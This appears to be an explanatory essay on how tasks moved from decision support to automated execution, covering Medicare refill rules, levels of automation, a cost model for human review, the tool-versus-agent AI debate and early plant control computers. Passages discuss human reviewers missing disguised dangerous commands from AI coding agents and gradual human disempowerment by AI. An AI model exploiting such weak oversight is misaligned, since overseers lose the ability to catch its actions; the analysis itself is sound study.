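# How Decision Support Became Automated Execution: Evidence from Industry, Finance, Medicine, Transport, Government and Software

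## What separates advice from automated action

Decision support gives a person information or a recommendation and does nothing further unless the person acts. In automated execution, the system's chosen action takes effect even if no one does anything. Between the plant computers of 1959 and the AI agents of 2026, many tasks passed from decision support to automated execution, including setting valves, placing stock orders, dosing insulin, braking cars and deciding on loans. A task's hand-over is the point at which it passes from one to the other.

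Reordering a prescription drug shows the difference. Suppose a patient takes one tablet a day and the pharmacy's computer holds the date of the last refill. The computer can only alert the patient that the tablets will run out on Friday. It can also recommend ordering thirty tablets of the same strength today, but leave the patient to place the order. If the system requires approval, the computer fills in the order and holds it until the patient says yes. If the patient has a veto instead, the computer tells the patient that the tablets will ship on Wednesday, and they ship unless the patient stops them in time.

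Now suppose the patient is away and reads none of these messages. After an alert, a recommendation or a request for approval, no tablets arrive. Under a veto, the tablets arrive and the patient is billed. Decision support differs from automated execution in what happens if the person does nothing. A system that needs approval before it acts is therefore decision support, no matter how much of the work the computer has already done. If the system acts unless someone vetoes it, that is automated execution, no matter how many warnings come first. Approval and veto can look almost identical on a screen, with one message and one button, and a designer can turn one into the other by changing the default.

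Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people, drew this line for real refills and later moved it. For 2014, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, told the companies selling its drug plans that pharmacies should get a patient's consent before each delivery the patient had not personally started. Its stated reason was waste, according to Citeline's *Part D 2014 Draft Call Letter Addresses Automatic Rx Refills*. CMS's *Reauthorization of Automatic Delivery Exceptions for 2015* (2014) kept the policy and applied the inaction test by rejecting "passive" consent, such as an automated message that drugs will ship "unless the beneficiary takes action to stop them".

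Even then, CMS made exceptions for plans that met certain conditions. These plans could ship new prescriptions without prior consent, and employer group plans could do the same with refills. Patients had to opt in and be able to leave easily, and the plan had to refund any drug that a patient reported as unwanted. These conditions gave patients ways to undo a shipment afterwards in place of a check beforehand.

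The agency went further for 2020, when, according to Health Management Associates, a consultancy, CMS would replace consent before each shipment with a voluntary automatic programme. Under the new policy, according to RISE's *New plan flexibility for Medicare Advantage brings opportunities for supplemental benefits*, plans could ship refills automatically after the first fill, once they had sent two reminders that let the patient opt out. Patients no longer had to approve these refills but could still refuse them. STRS Ohio's *Consent Policy for Medicare Part D Prescriptions Explained*, a notice from a teachers' pension fund, still listed consent as a requirement for some new prescriptions, including those for patients who had not used the mail pharmacy in the past twelve months.

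The Medicare rules also show that the test must specify a person and an action. When a doctor sends a prescription electronically to a pharmacy, the doctor has acted, but CMS counted only what the patient did. A patient who joins an automatic programme agrees once, to the programme, and each later shipment goes out unless the patient objects.

### Ten levels and four functions

The best-known attempt to grade such arrangements is a ten-level scale by Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed how people control undersea vehicles and mechanical arms from a distance, and how much of that work a computer might take over. The original scale ran to three pages, and later authors usually condense it. The table uses the short version from *Automation*, a textbook chapter by Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta (2025), and adds a column for the inaction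 test.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Suggests one action | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Carries out the action if the person approves | Nothing happens |
| 6 | Allows a set time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
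| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it so decides | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | The action goes ahead |

Advice becomes automated action between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale. At level 5 the computer waits for approval, while from level 6 it can act without it. This is the only step on the scale that changes the default, but it is easy to blur. Hornbæk and colleagues assign "levels 5–8" to an aircraft system that takes control to avoid hitting the ground if the pilot fails to act. By their own table, the system cannot be at level 5, because it does not wait for the pilot's approval.

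Above the line, the levels differ mainly in what the person learns and when. The scale omits the case where a computer announces what it is about to do and then does it, with no time for a veto. Inagaki (2018), in *自動化レベル* ("Levels of automation"), adds this case as level 6.5, between the timed veto and the report after the fact, and considers it important in both theory and practice.

The low-supply alert has no comfortable place in the table. It offers no options, so it seems to belong at level 1, yet the computer has tracked the supply and worked out when it will end. The trouble is that the scale grades the choosing and carrying out of an action, and a good deal of work comes before that. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with this by splitting the work into four functions, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree:

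- Information acquisition is sensing and recording. For the refill, the computer logs each dispensing date and quantity.
- Information analysis is inference from those records, such as a forecast of the day the tablets run out.
- Decision and action selection is the choice among alternatives: whether to reorder, how much, and when.
- Action implementation is carrying out the choice. The pharmacy charges the patient and ships the box.

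A pharmacy could fully automate its record-keeping and forecasting but leave a person to choose what to order and place the order. Another could have patients make every decision by telephone and a robot pack the tablets. Calling both pharmacies "half automated" would hide the important difference, which is the stage they automate.

Analysis and decision are the hardest pair to separate. Hornbæk and colleagues locate the difference in values, because a system can't choose an action without assuming, explicitly or not, how bad each outcome would be. Forecasting that the tablets will run out on Friday doesn't require judging whether a wasted box is worse than a missed dose, but a reorder rule does, even if nobody wrote the trade-off down. So the system has already made part of the decision before a person is asked to approve its recommendation.

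Researchers disagree about how useful the levels are. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that the framework predicts human performance well enough to guide the design of complex workplaces. Shneiderman (2020) objects to a single scale running from human control to computer control, and proposes two separate dimensions so that a designer can aim for a lot of both. According to Shneiderman, Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. These are good reasons not to choose a design by its level, but they matter much less when the levels are used only to record who acts by default and when that changed.

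### When approval is only nominal

Approval is nominal when the rules require a person to say yes, but the person does so with such speed or uniformity that it rarely changes the outcome. A task can remain formally at level 5 even when approval has become nominal. Suppose a pharmacy clerk must approve every refill that a computer proposes, and receives 300 proposals an hour, or one every twelve seconds. The clerk soon approves all of them. By the inaction test this is still decision support, since nothing would ship if the clerk did nothing, but in practice every proposed refill ships.

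A low refusal rate does not prove that a clerk is rubber-stamping a computer's proposals. Suppose one proposal in 100 is wrong and the clerk catches 90% of the wrong ones. The clerk then refuses 0.9% of all proposals, leaving aside any good ones refused by mistake. If ten in 100 are wrong and the clerk catches only 9% of those, the refusal rate is also 0.9%. A careful clerk with a good computer can therefore have the same refusal rate as a careless clerk with a bad one. To tell them apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the time spent on each decision or the clerk's responses to errors planted in the queue.

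Careless staff are probably not the main cause. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of a design standard, advised that users need meaningful tasks at any level of automation, because people cannot stay aware passively. A clerk whose only task is to press yes has very little to keep them aware. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related "irony of automation". Designers automate whatever they can and leave a person to do what was too hard or too expensive to automate. That person then matters more than before, as the last check on the machine's errors.

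Automation also changes how people do the work that remains, as Janssen, Donker and colleagues (2019) stress in *History and future of human-automation interaction*. They describe three ways this goes wrong. "Misuse" is relying on a system too much, "disuse" is relying on it too little, often after false alarms, and "abuse" is introducing it without thinking through the consequences. Nominal approval is usually misuse by the approver, and it may also be abuse by the organisation that set the pace of 300 an hour.

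An organisation may keep a nominal approval step because a signature satisfies a rule or gives a court a person to hold responsible. The label "advisory" is therefore weak evidence that a person makes the decision. Readers also need to know what happens if the person does nothing, and how often the person's answer changes the outcome.

### What pushes a hand-over and what slows it

Three pressures toward automation recur, and the most obvious is the cost of human attention. A pharmacy that proposes 10,000 refills a day and spends one minute approving each needs about 167 hours of staff time daily, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. If staff approve nearly every refill, the pharmacy has an obvious reason to drop the approval step, though whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm the rare wrong refill does. Hornbæk and colleagues describe "maximum automation", giving the machine every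 task it can do, as a popular strategy for cutting costs.

Latency, the time between an event and the response to it, creates a different pressure to automate. A refill can wait a day for an answer. But if an action is useful only within two seconds and a person needs ten to reply, requiring approval means the action will always come too late, and more staff will not help. A veto has the same limit, because half a second is too little time for a person to object. Janssen and colleagues searched fifty years of one research journal and found automated systems increasingly appearing in time-sensitive or safety-critical settings. Their count of 218 articles out of 3,249 reflects what researchers chose to study, which is at best a rough guide to what industry installed.

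Liability, meaning legal responsibility for harm and the duty to pay for it, can encourage or discourage automation. A firm has a reason to automate an action if it fears blame for acting late or not at all, but a reason to require and record a person's approval if it fears blame for acting wrongly. The ten levels of automation don't show who is liable, and quite different people can be liable for two systems at level 6. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reported that one of the criticisms collected by the engineer David Kaber is that levels of automation "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes".

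Four main factors counter these pressures. The most direct is unreliable equipment, since a person can reject a bad recommendation but not a bad action the system has already taken. Users' beliefs about reliability also matter. In an experiment with a simulated crane, summarised by Hornbæk and colleagues, people's choice between automation and manual control depended on how accurate they thought the automation was and how easy they found the job themselves.

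Professional resistance comes from people whose judgement the system would replace or overrule. They resist partly to protect their jobs and standing, and partly because they reasonably want more information about the system. When researchers interviewed 21 pathologists who used a neural network to help diagnose prostate cancer, the pathologists wanted to know its strengths and limits, its design objective and its training data.

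Law can forbid automated action, attach conditions to it, as Medicare did with refills, or remove existing restrictions. The difficulty of integration gets less attention than it deserves. A system that only advises needs just a screen, while one that acts must be connected to the valve, the bank account or the shipping desk and be able to recover when an action fails halfway. Home automation faced this obstacle for more than a decade, as users found their lighting, sensors and audio systems inflexible, hard to manage and hard to set up securely.

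### What each kind of evidence can show

No single kind of record is enough to establish when a hand-over happened, why, and what effects it had. Archival records such as manuals, memos and old rules are good for establishing dates. The CMS documents, for example, show the years when the refill policy changed, but not how many pharmacies followed it or whether waste fell.

A researcher could randomly assign some patients to approval and others to a veto, and compare missed doses and unwanted boxes, at least for the patients and pharmacies in the trial. The trial would not show why a pharmacy would choose one arrangement over the other.

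Accident reports and complaint files often explain in detail how something went wrong, but they leave out the cases that went well. A file of complaints about unwanted drugs omits the deliveries that satisfied patients, so calculating a rate of harm from it requires a separate count of all deliveries.

Usage logs cover the ordinary cases that investigators never see, but they record only what people did, not why. If a log shows that a patient didn't challenge any of twelve refills in a row, the patient may have wanted them all or may never have opened the messages.

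## Theory: when removing human approval pays

A firm thinking of dropping an approval step has to compare what the reviewer saves with what the reviewer costs. The saving comes from catching the machine's errors. The costs are the reviewer's time, the delay, and the good actions the reviewer turns down by mistake. Review is worth keeping if

p·r·L > c + d + (1 − p)·f·B

On the left, p is the machine's error rate, r is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. On the right, c is the cost of the review and d is the cost of the delay. In the last term, 1 − p is the share of actions that are good, f is the share of those that the reviewer wrongly rejects, and B is the value of each good action.

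In this invented example, a pharmacy's computer proposes refills and a clerk reviews each one. The computer gets 2% of them wrong, and an error that gets through costs $1,000. The clerk catches half the errors but wrongly refuses 5% of the good refills, which are worth $40 each. Each review costs $3 for the clerk's time (five minutes at $36 an hour) and $1 in delay. Review then saves 2% × 50% × $1,000 = $10.00 per refill and costs $3 + $1 + (98% × 5% × $40) = $5.96, so the pharmacy should keep it.

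If the computer's error rate falls to 1%, review saves $5.00 and costs $5.98, so it is no longer worth keeping. The clerk is as good as before, but there are fewer errors to catch. With these numbers, review costs more than it saves once the error rate drops below about 1.2%.

If the error rate stays at 2% but the clerk catches only 13.6% of the errors, review saves $2.72 and costs $5.96, so the pharmacy should again remove it. The 13.6% is how often people caught a disguised dangerous command in tests behind Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. But the computer still gets one refill in fifty wrong, so the pharmacy might do better to raise the catch rate above 30%, where review starts to pay again.

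*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a similar rule, under which review pays only if it lowers the chance of error by more than c/L, the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. For a $3 review and a $1,000 loss, that is 0.3 percentage points. No single confidence threshold therefore suits every field on a form, because a wrong digit costs more in some fields than in others.

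An average error rate can also be misleading. Suppose 90 refills in 100 are routine, with an error rate of 0.5%, and the other ten are unusual, with an error rate of 15.5%. The average is still 2%. Reviewing all 100 yields a net gain of $404, while reviewing only the ten unusual ones yields about $718. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves more generally that, with a limited budget for review, the best policy is to send people the cases with the largest expected saving, and that each further case saves less than the one before. This works only if the machine's estimates of its own error rate are accurate.

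One AI model roughly followed this arithmetic when *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested it as a reviewer of AI drafts. Its instructions put the time for a full check at 27 minutes and the time lost to an escaped error at ten hours, so checking everything saved time on average once the error rate passed 4.5%. Almost every review checked either all the lines or none, and the model switched from none to all near that rate. At 5%, where the two choices nearly tie, 54% of reviews checked every line. However, the model was given the error rate and both times, and a pharmacy clerk usually has none of these figures. A firm that reviews everything also sees only the errors its reviewers catch, so it can't work out the error rate, r, without planting some errors.

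### When a signature is worth more than a check

So far L has been the whole loss, whoever bears it. But a firm cares about the part it has to pay, and in some fields a professional's signature legally reduces that part. Suppose the pharmacy pays all of L for an unreviewed error but only 30% of L if a pharmacist signed off. Let the error rate be 1% and the catch rate 13.6%.

Without review, the pharmacy expects to pay $10.00 per refill. With review, 0.864% of refills still go wrong at $300 each, an average of $2.59 per refill. Review therefore saves the pharmacy $7.41 per refill and costs $5.98, so the pharmacy keeps the reviewer even though the reviewer catches very little.

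Only $1.36 of that saving comes from catching errors. The other $6.05 is loss that the firm has shifted to someone else. Across all parties, the review costs $4.62 more per refill than it saves, though the firm gains $1.43. In the table, "firm's share" is the part of the loss that the firm pays after a signature.

| Error rate | Errors caught | Firm's share | Review saves the firm | Review costs | Result |
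|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 100% | $10.00 | $5.96 | Keep |
| 1% | 50% | 100% | $5.00 | $5.98 | Drop |
| 2% | 13.6% | 100% | $2.72 | $5.96 | Drop |
| 1% | 13.6% | 100% | $1.36 | $5.98 | Drop |
| 1% | 13.6% | 30% | $7.41 | $5.98 | Keep |
| 1% | 0% | 30% | $7.00 | $5.98 | Keep |

The last row is the purest case of nominal approval: the reviewer catches nothing, and the firm still wants the signature.

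However, a pharmacist who takes on $6.05 of expected loss with each signature ought to demand better pay or check more carefully. If the pharmacist charged the full $6.05, the firm's advantage would vanish. So nominal approval pays only if the signer underestimates the risk, can't refuse it, or doesn't bear it. The last condition holds if the loss falls on a patient who can't prove that anyone was careless.

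### Why reviewers get worse as machines get better

The inequality treats r as fixed, but automation probably lowers it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how this happens to plant operators who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. Manual skill fades without use, so a once-expert operator who takes over may make the process oscillate around its target. Operators who have only been watching also lack a current picture of the plant. Those who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what it was doing.

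It is also hard to keep watching a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, put the limit of effective attention at about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The half-hour limit fits a quiet control room better than a clerk's queue of 300 refills an hour, where the problem is haste.

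Bainbridge's point about knowledge applies to both. If a firm installed a computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has little basis for rejecting its decisions. The computer works faster and weighs more factors, so the operator can judge only whether a decision looks acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Working out each decision independently doesn't solve the problem either. Operators did this in one study Bainbridge cited, and the system performed worse with the computer's help than without it, because checking the computer added to their workload.

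Bainbridge still did not recommend removing the operator. The paper's remedies include a short period of hands-on control in each shift and practice on simulators, which protect r by raising c. Operators of the most successful automated plants may need the most training, because they get the least practice. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response, and advised against building the plant if no such response was possible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

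The inequality leaves out that last option, since it compares only review with no review. In the pharmacy example, if there is no time for review and the error rate is above about 3.8%, the average refill loses money, so the pharmacy should stop the automatic refills.

Economic models predict a similar decline in checking even when workers don't tire or lose skill. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. Each extra unit of checking costs more and finds fewer errors, and a more accurate AI leaves fewer to find. The worker also counts only their own loss from a mistake, which may be much smaller than the employer's. A rational worker can therefore check less than the employer would want, and a small change in ability can move the worker from careful checking to none. In the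 pharmacy example, if the catch rate r fell in proportion to the error rate p, halving p to 1% would cut r to 25%. The saving from review would then fall from $10.00 to $2.50, rather than to $5.00 if r stayed constant.

Programmers face the same incentive. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), skimming an AI's code becomes rational when the consequences of a missed defect feel remote, even for someone who means to be careful. Making checks easier may not be enough to solve this. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) reports three user studies of an AI agent that operates a computer. A new interface for finding the agent's errors made participants more confident in their decisions but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

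### Who should hold the authority

If people slacken when a machine is in charge, a firm might leave them in charge to keep them working. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) model this idea in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. A firm wants to choose the best of several projects. An AI identifies the firm's favourite with probability E. An employee has probability e of learning what the projects are worth, and a higher e takes more effort. If the AI has authority, it chooses the firm's favourite when it finds it, and otherwise takes the employee's suggestion. If the employee has authority, they choose their own favourite when they find it, and otherwise take the AI's suggestion. The firm gets the full value B from its own favourite and αB from the employee's. When the firm's favourite is chosen, the employee gets a share β of what their own would have given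 them.

The employee works harder when holding authority, because the effort is then more likely to decide the outcome. With the simplest cost of effort that the economists use, the employee's effort e is 1 − βE if the employee has authority and 1 − E if the AI has it. If E is 0.6, α is 0.9 and β is 0.5, effort is 0.7 with authority and 0.4 without. The firm gets 0.81B if the employee decides and 0.744B if the AI does, so it should leave the decision with the employee.

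A better AI can make the firm worse off. In the same example with the AI in charge, raising E from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the firm's payoff from 0.776B to 0.725B. The AI contributes 0.3B more, but the employee contributes 0.351B less, because they put in less effort and the firm needs their suggestion less often. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm might choose an "unreliable" AI, or an "antagonistic" one whose suggestions the employee dislikes enough to work to avoid them. Once E reaches α, though, giving the AI authority is always best.

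This is theory without data, and it concerns finding good options more than catching bad ones. But it shows that a firm can sensibly keep a person in charge of a task the machine does quite well, even when no law or liability is involved. Conversely, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, shows that people will delegate some decisions even when human input would improve them. In the pharmacy example, this happens when r is above zero but too low to cover the cost of review.

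### Tools and agents

The best-known argument for limiting software to advice comes from a debate about superhuman AI. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, objected that a charity working on the dangers of such AI had neglected the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". Both calculate which action would score best by some measure, but a tool shows the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense, because it scores routes and leaves the driving to the user. Since a programmer can usually separate the calculation from the execution, Karnofsky thought that even very powerful AI could run in "tool mode", which would be far safer and would let people test a system before trusting it.

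Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents is nearly the same as the one between decision support and automated execution. Karnofsky's argument was about what is safe and feasible, and did not depend on everyone choosing tools. One objection was that people would build agents to win a race for power. Karnofsky replied that such people would also ignore theories of safe AI, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. Even Karnofsky treated human approval as partly temporary, accepting that a system might skip some human reviews of its proposals to collect data once those steps had clearly worked as intended.

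Four years later the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would beat tools both economically and in intelligence. If a person accounts for half the time a trading system takes to reach a decision, even an infinitely fast computer can only double the system's speed, and a rival with no person in the loop will beat it. Agents would also be more intelligent, because a system that can act can choose which data to collect, how long to compute and when to stop, and so learns more from less data. An adaptive trial, for instance, can often finish with a fraction of the subjects that a fixed one needs. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave as a tool by declining to act, so given enough data to learn when to do so, it should never perform worse than a tool.

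The argument from intelligence is weaker than it seems, because many of the actions on Gwern's list take place inside the computer, such as deciding which part of an image to examine. A system could take all of those actions freely and still wait for a person's approval before it shipped a box or moved money. And even if an agent can match a tool's performance, that does not reduce L, the damage from a wrong action.

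The economic argument holds up better, though only where saving time matters. Halving the delay may decide whether a trading firm survives, but it makes almost no difference to a patient who has ten days of tablets left.

Gwern's best example is "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, people mostly picked among moves that the computer suggested. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won by exploiting the opposing human's mistakes, even slips of the mouse. In terms of the inequality, people now lost more by rejecting good moves than they gained by catching bad ones. They still helped by preparing openings before the game, so their useful work had moved from approving each move to setting up the system in advance.

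Karnofsky had thought that people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default, and on that point Gwern was closer to what happened. AI companies now sell agents because their users want them, a point also made in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superhuman AI. But Gwern conceded that law and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents in particular fields.

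### Is full automation the natural end point?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from competition to whole societies. Economies and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits, for example, has less reason to heed its citizens. This can happen without any AI seizing power. Firms that keep strict human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their money to influence the rules. Kulveit and colleagues expect mandatory oversight to serve mostly as a stopgap, because the more value a rule gives up, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

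In the pharmacy example, the competitive pressure to drop review grows as the machine improves. At an error rate of 1%, with a clerk who catches half the errors, a pharmacy that keeps review is 98 cents per refill worse off than a rival that drops it. At 0.1%, the gap is about $5.50. The inequality also omits Kulveit and colleagues' main worry, since no firm's L includes the public's interest in keeping people influential. The combined result could therefore be bad even if every firm calculated its own costs and benefits correctly.

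Whether the process would be irreversible is much less certain. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and shows a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People who see control slipping away may organise, strike or vote for restrictions. The objection is fair but a little overstated, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation and cultural resistance, though they expect incentives to weaken both. Medicare's refill rules give some support to each side, since the agency began requiring approval for 2014 but had largely replaced that requirement with a veto by 2020.

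The historian and engineer David Mindell rejects the idea that technology heads towards full autonomy. He claims "40 years' worth of examples" from the deep sea, space and aviation in *Robots and us*, an MIT News article on his 2015 book *Our Robots, Ourselves*. Engineers expected undersea vehicles to become fully automatic, but better communications made them more useful with some human control. Planners first imagined the Apollo astronauts as passengers, but the astronauts ended up handling the moon landings. Airline pilots constantly make small corrections and catch mistakes, including those of air traffic controllers. Mindell's ideal is "the perfect 5" on the ten-level scale, the last level at which the computer waits for approval. Hathaway's review lists three "myths" that Mindell attacks in the book: that technology moves in a line from direct human control to full autonomy, that machines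 replace jobs one for one, and that robots can ever work entirely on their own.

Mindell's cases are good evidence that control doesn't always move from people to machines. The undersea vehicles are the clearest example, because control moved back towards people when better communications made it easier to involve them. But Mindell chose fields with expensive vehicles, highly trained operators and terrible accidents, where L and r are high and review should survive anyway. His cases are weaker evidence about what happens with a million small refills or stock orders.

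Mindell also predicted that fully driverless cars would not be the most successful kind. Taxis with nobody at the wheel now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which counts against the prediction. Remote staff still help these taxis out of difficulty, and Mindell could rightly reply that those staff are the human part of the system, but the taxis do not need their approval before making a turn.

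### Predictions

If the inequality is roughly right, fast tasks should pass to machines early. In the original pharmacy example, with a 2% error rate and a clerk who catches half the errors, review stops being worthwhile once the delay costs more than $5.04 per action. In trading or emergency braking, a delay of a few seconds can cost far more. Tasks where errors cause small losses should also pass to machines early, because review in the same example is worthwhile only if the loss per error is at least $596. Refunds and other ways of undoing a mistake lower that loss, so they should make automation more likely. Ivanov (2023), in *Automated decision-making*, uses conceptual analysis to reach a similar conclusion, that removing the person best suits quick, standardised, frequent decisions where a mistake does little harm.

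Hand-overs should also be partial. A firm that can tell routine cases from unusual ones has good reason to automate the routine cases and keep people reviewing the rest. The remaining reviewers will then see a harder mix of cases, and may look slower and less accurate even if their skill hasn't changed.

Nominal approval should last longest where a signature shifts liability, and changes in the law should affect it even when the technology stays the same. With an error rate of 1% and a catch rate of 13.6%, the pharmacy keeps its reviewer only while a signature reduces the pharmacy's share of the loss to below about 47%. A court ruling that raised that share to 60% would remove the pharmacy's reason for the signature, unless another rule required it.

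Approval can also return, either because an accident shows that L was higher than anyone thought or because better communications make review less expensive. Two patterns would count against the model. One is a fast task whose errors do little harm but which stays under approval for decades, though no law, liability or technical obstacle requires it. The other is a slow task whose errors do great harm, but for which firms stop requiring approval while reviewers still catch most mistakes.

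## Plant archives: how control computers moved from advising operators to setting valves

Chemical plants and oil refineries are a good first test of the prediction that fast tasks pass to machines early. The fastest task in a plant is moving the valves, which was already automatic before digital computers arrived. Pitt reports in *Taking a Look Back at Control* that air-powered controllers became standard in the oil, gas and chemical industries during the 1940s. Each controller compared a measurement, such as a temperature, with a target value, called the set point, and moved a valve to bring the measurement closer to it. Engineers call this a closed loop because the measurements drive the adjustments directly.

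People still chose the set points. The computers of the late 1950s first helped operators with that choice and then took it over.

### From printed advice to set points

The first digital equipment in plants only kept records. Bennett (2002), in *Control and the Digital Computer*, explains that instrument makers saw the new technology as a better way to record and display readings, not as a way to control anything. Their data loggers scanned many instruments in turn and typed out the results. The first computer in an industrial plant, at a Louisiana power company in September 1958, was used only for monitoring.

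A more ambitious use was the "operating guide", a printed table of what operators should do as conditions changed. Phister (1959), in *How To Plan Computer Control*, thought such guides would rarely work. Changes in raw materials, weather and equipment wear shifted the best set points several times a day, and sometimes every minute, so the advice went out of date. A table covering every combination of conditions would be too cumbersome to use, since even four variables with ten possible values each would need 10,000 entries.

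Phister was director of engineering at Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge (TRW), which sold the alternative, a computer that read the instruments and adjusted the set points itself. A system cost $200,000 to $300,000. Phister's rule was to install one where the value a process added each year, multiplied by the largest improvement expected, came to at least half the system's cost. A process that added $2 million a year and might improve by 6% would gain $120,000, enough to justify a $240,000 system.

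In March 1959, a TRW computer went on-line at Texaco's Port Arthur refinery in Texas, controlling a unit that made gasoline from propylene. Bennett calls it the first industrial control system based on a digital computer. The computer took in 103 measurements and had 14 outputs. Five outputs set the reactor's feed valves directly, and the other nine adjusted the set points of conventional controllers. All 14 took effect if the operator did nothing, which puts Port Arthur at level 6 or higher on the ten-level scale.

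Texaco made the change to increase yield. Pitt reports that the computer cost $98,000, raised the conversion of propylene from 80% to 91% and paid for itself in less than three years. The Computer History Museum's *Texaco refinery, Port Arthur, Texas* also credits it with lower catalyst costs. These figures compare the unit with and without a computer, so they don't show how much of the gain Texaco would have got if the computer had printed its advice and operators had followed it.

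Monsanto's ammonia plant at Luling, Louisiana, shows more clearly what closing the loop added. The plant's output depended on its compressors, whose capacity changed with the air temperature. Operators made large changes to the flow several times a shift at best. The computer made them every eight minutes, or 60 times in an eight-hour shift, and each change meant resetting many flow controllers. An operator would have struggled to keep up with printed advice at that rate. However, this account comes from *On Stream Computers* by Laspe, another TRW engineer, who says the predicted gains were realised but treats the financial figures as proprietary.

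Operators kept several jobs. Under Phister's plan, if the computer failed, the set points would stay at their last values while the operator took over. Because this might happen only every couple of months, Phister wanted operators "kept in training", 24 years before Bainbridge described how operators' skills fade.

By May 1962 manufacturers had sold 159 control computers, 43 of them for chemical and petroleum plants. These figures overstate how much control had passed to machines, since Laspe's own list describes about a quarter of the installations as loggers.

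### Direct digital control

At Port Arthur and Luling, the computer mostly told other controllers what to aim for. Direct digital control replaced those controllers with a single computer that worked out each valve's movement in turn. Kloch and Schoeffler (1964), in *Direct digital control at the threshold*, describe the cycle:

1. A sensor turns a flow, pressure or temperature into an electrical signal, and a converter turns the signal into a number.
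2. The computer checks the number against fixed limits. If it is outside them, the computer sounds an alarm and returns control to the operator.
3. Otherwise the computer subtracts the measurement from the set point to get the error.
4. It calculates a change in the valve's position from this error and the previous one.
5. A motor or air-powered actuator moves the valve, and the computer goes on to the next loop.

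Engineers agreed that the computer should repeat this at least every second for a flow, every five seconds for a pressure and every ten seconds for a temperature. The calculation in step 4 is short. In the form given by Smith (1970), in *Digital Control of Industrial Processes*, and without a third term that most controllers left out, it is

change in valve = K·(e − e′) + (K·T/Tᵢ)·e

Here e is the current error, e′ is the previous error, and T is the time between measurements. K and Tᵢ are settings that engineers tune for each loop. Suppose a flow should be 100 litres a minute, but it was 97 one second ago and is 96 now, so the error has grown from 3 to 4. If K is 0.5, T is one second and Tᵢ is ten seconds, the valve opens by 0.5 × 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.7 percentage points. If the error is still 4 a second later, the first term is zero, but the second opens the valve by another 0.2 points and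 continues to adjust it until the error is gone.

In 1959, the British company ICI began working with the computer maker Ferranti on such a system for a soda ash plant at Fleetwood in Lancashire. It went live in November 1962 with 224 inputs and 98 control loops. Engineers programmed it by plugging pegs into a board, one peg for each bit.

Monsanto did this first, though on a much smaller scale. Bennett writes that public mention of the Fleetwood project in 1961 prompted Monsanto's engineers to set up a quick trial with TRW at an ethylene plant in Texas City. The trial started in March 1962 and lasted three months. A computer controlled ten loops on one distillation column and measured each variable once a second. According to Kloch and Schoeffler, all ten loops responded at least as well as under conventional controllers, and most responded more smoothly and quickly.

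Under direct digital control, computers mostly took over work that was already automatic, so they replaced other machines more than people. Histories of computing nevertheless treat it as the moment when computers took charge of a plant. The table shows why the hand-over at Port Arthur was more important. Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for a computer that adjusts other controllers' set points.

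| Arrangement | Who or what chooses the set point | What moves the valve | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data logger | Operator | Analogue controller | The set point stays the same |
| Operating guide | Operator, using printed advice | Analogue controller | The set point stays the same |
| Supervisory control | Computer | Analogue controller | The computer changes the set point |
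| Direct digital control | Operator or a second computer | Computer | The computer holds the current set point |

### Why it spread slowly

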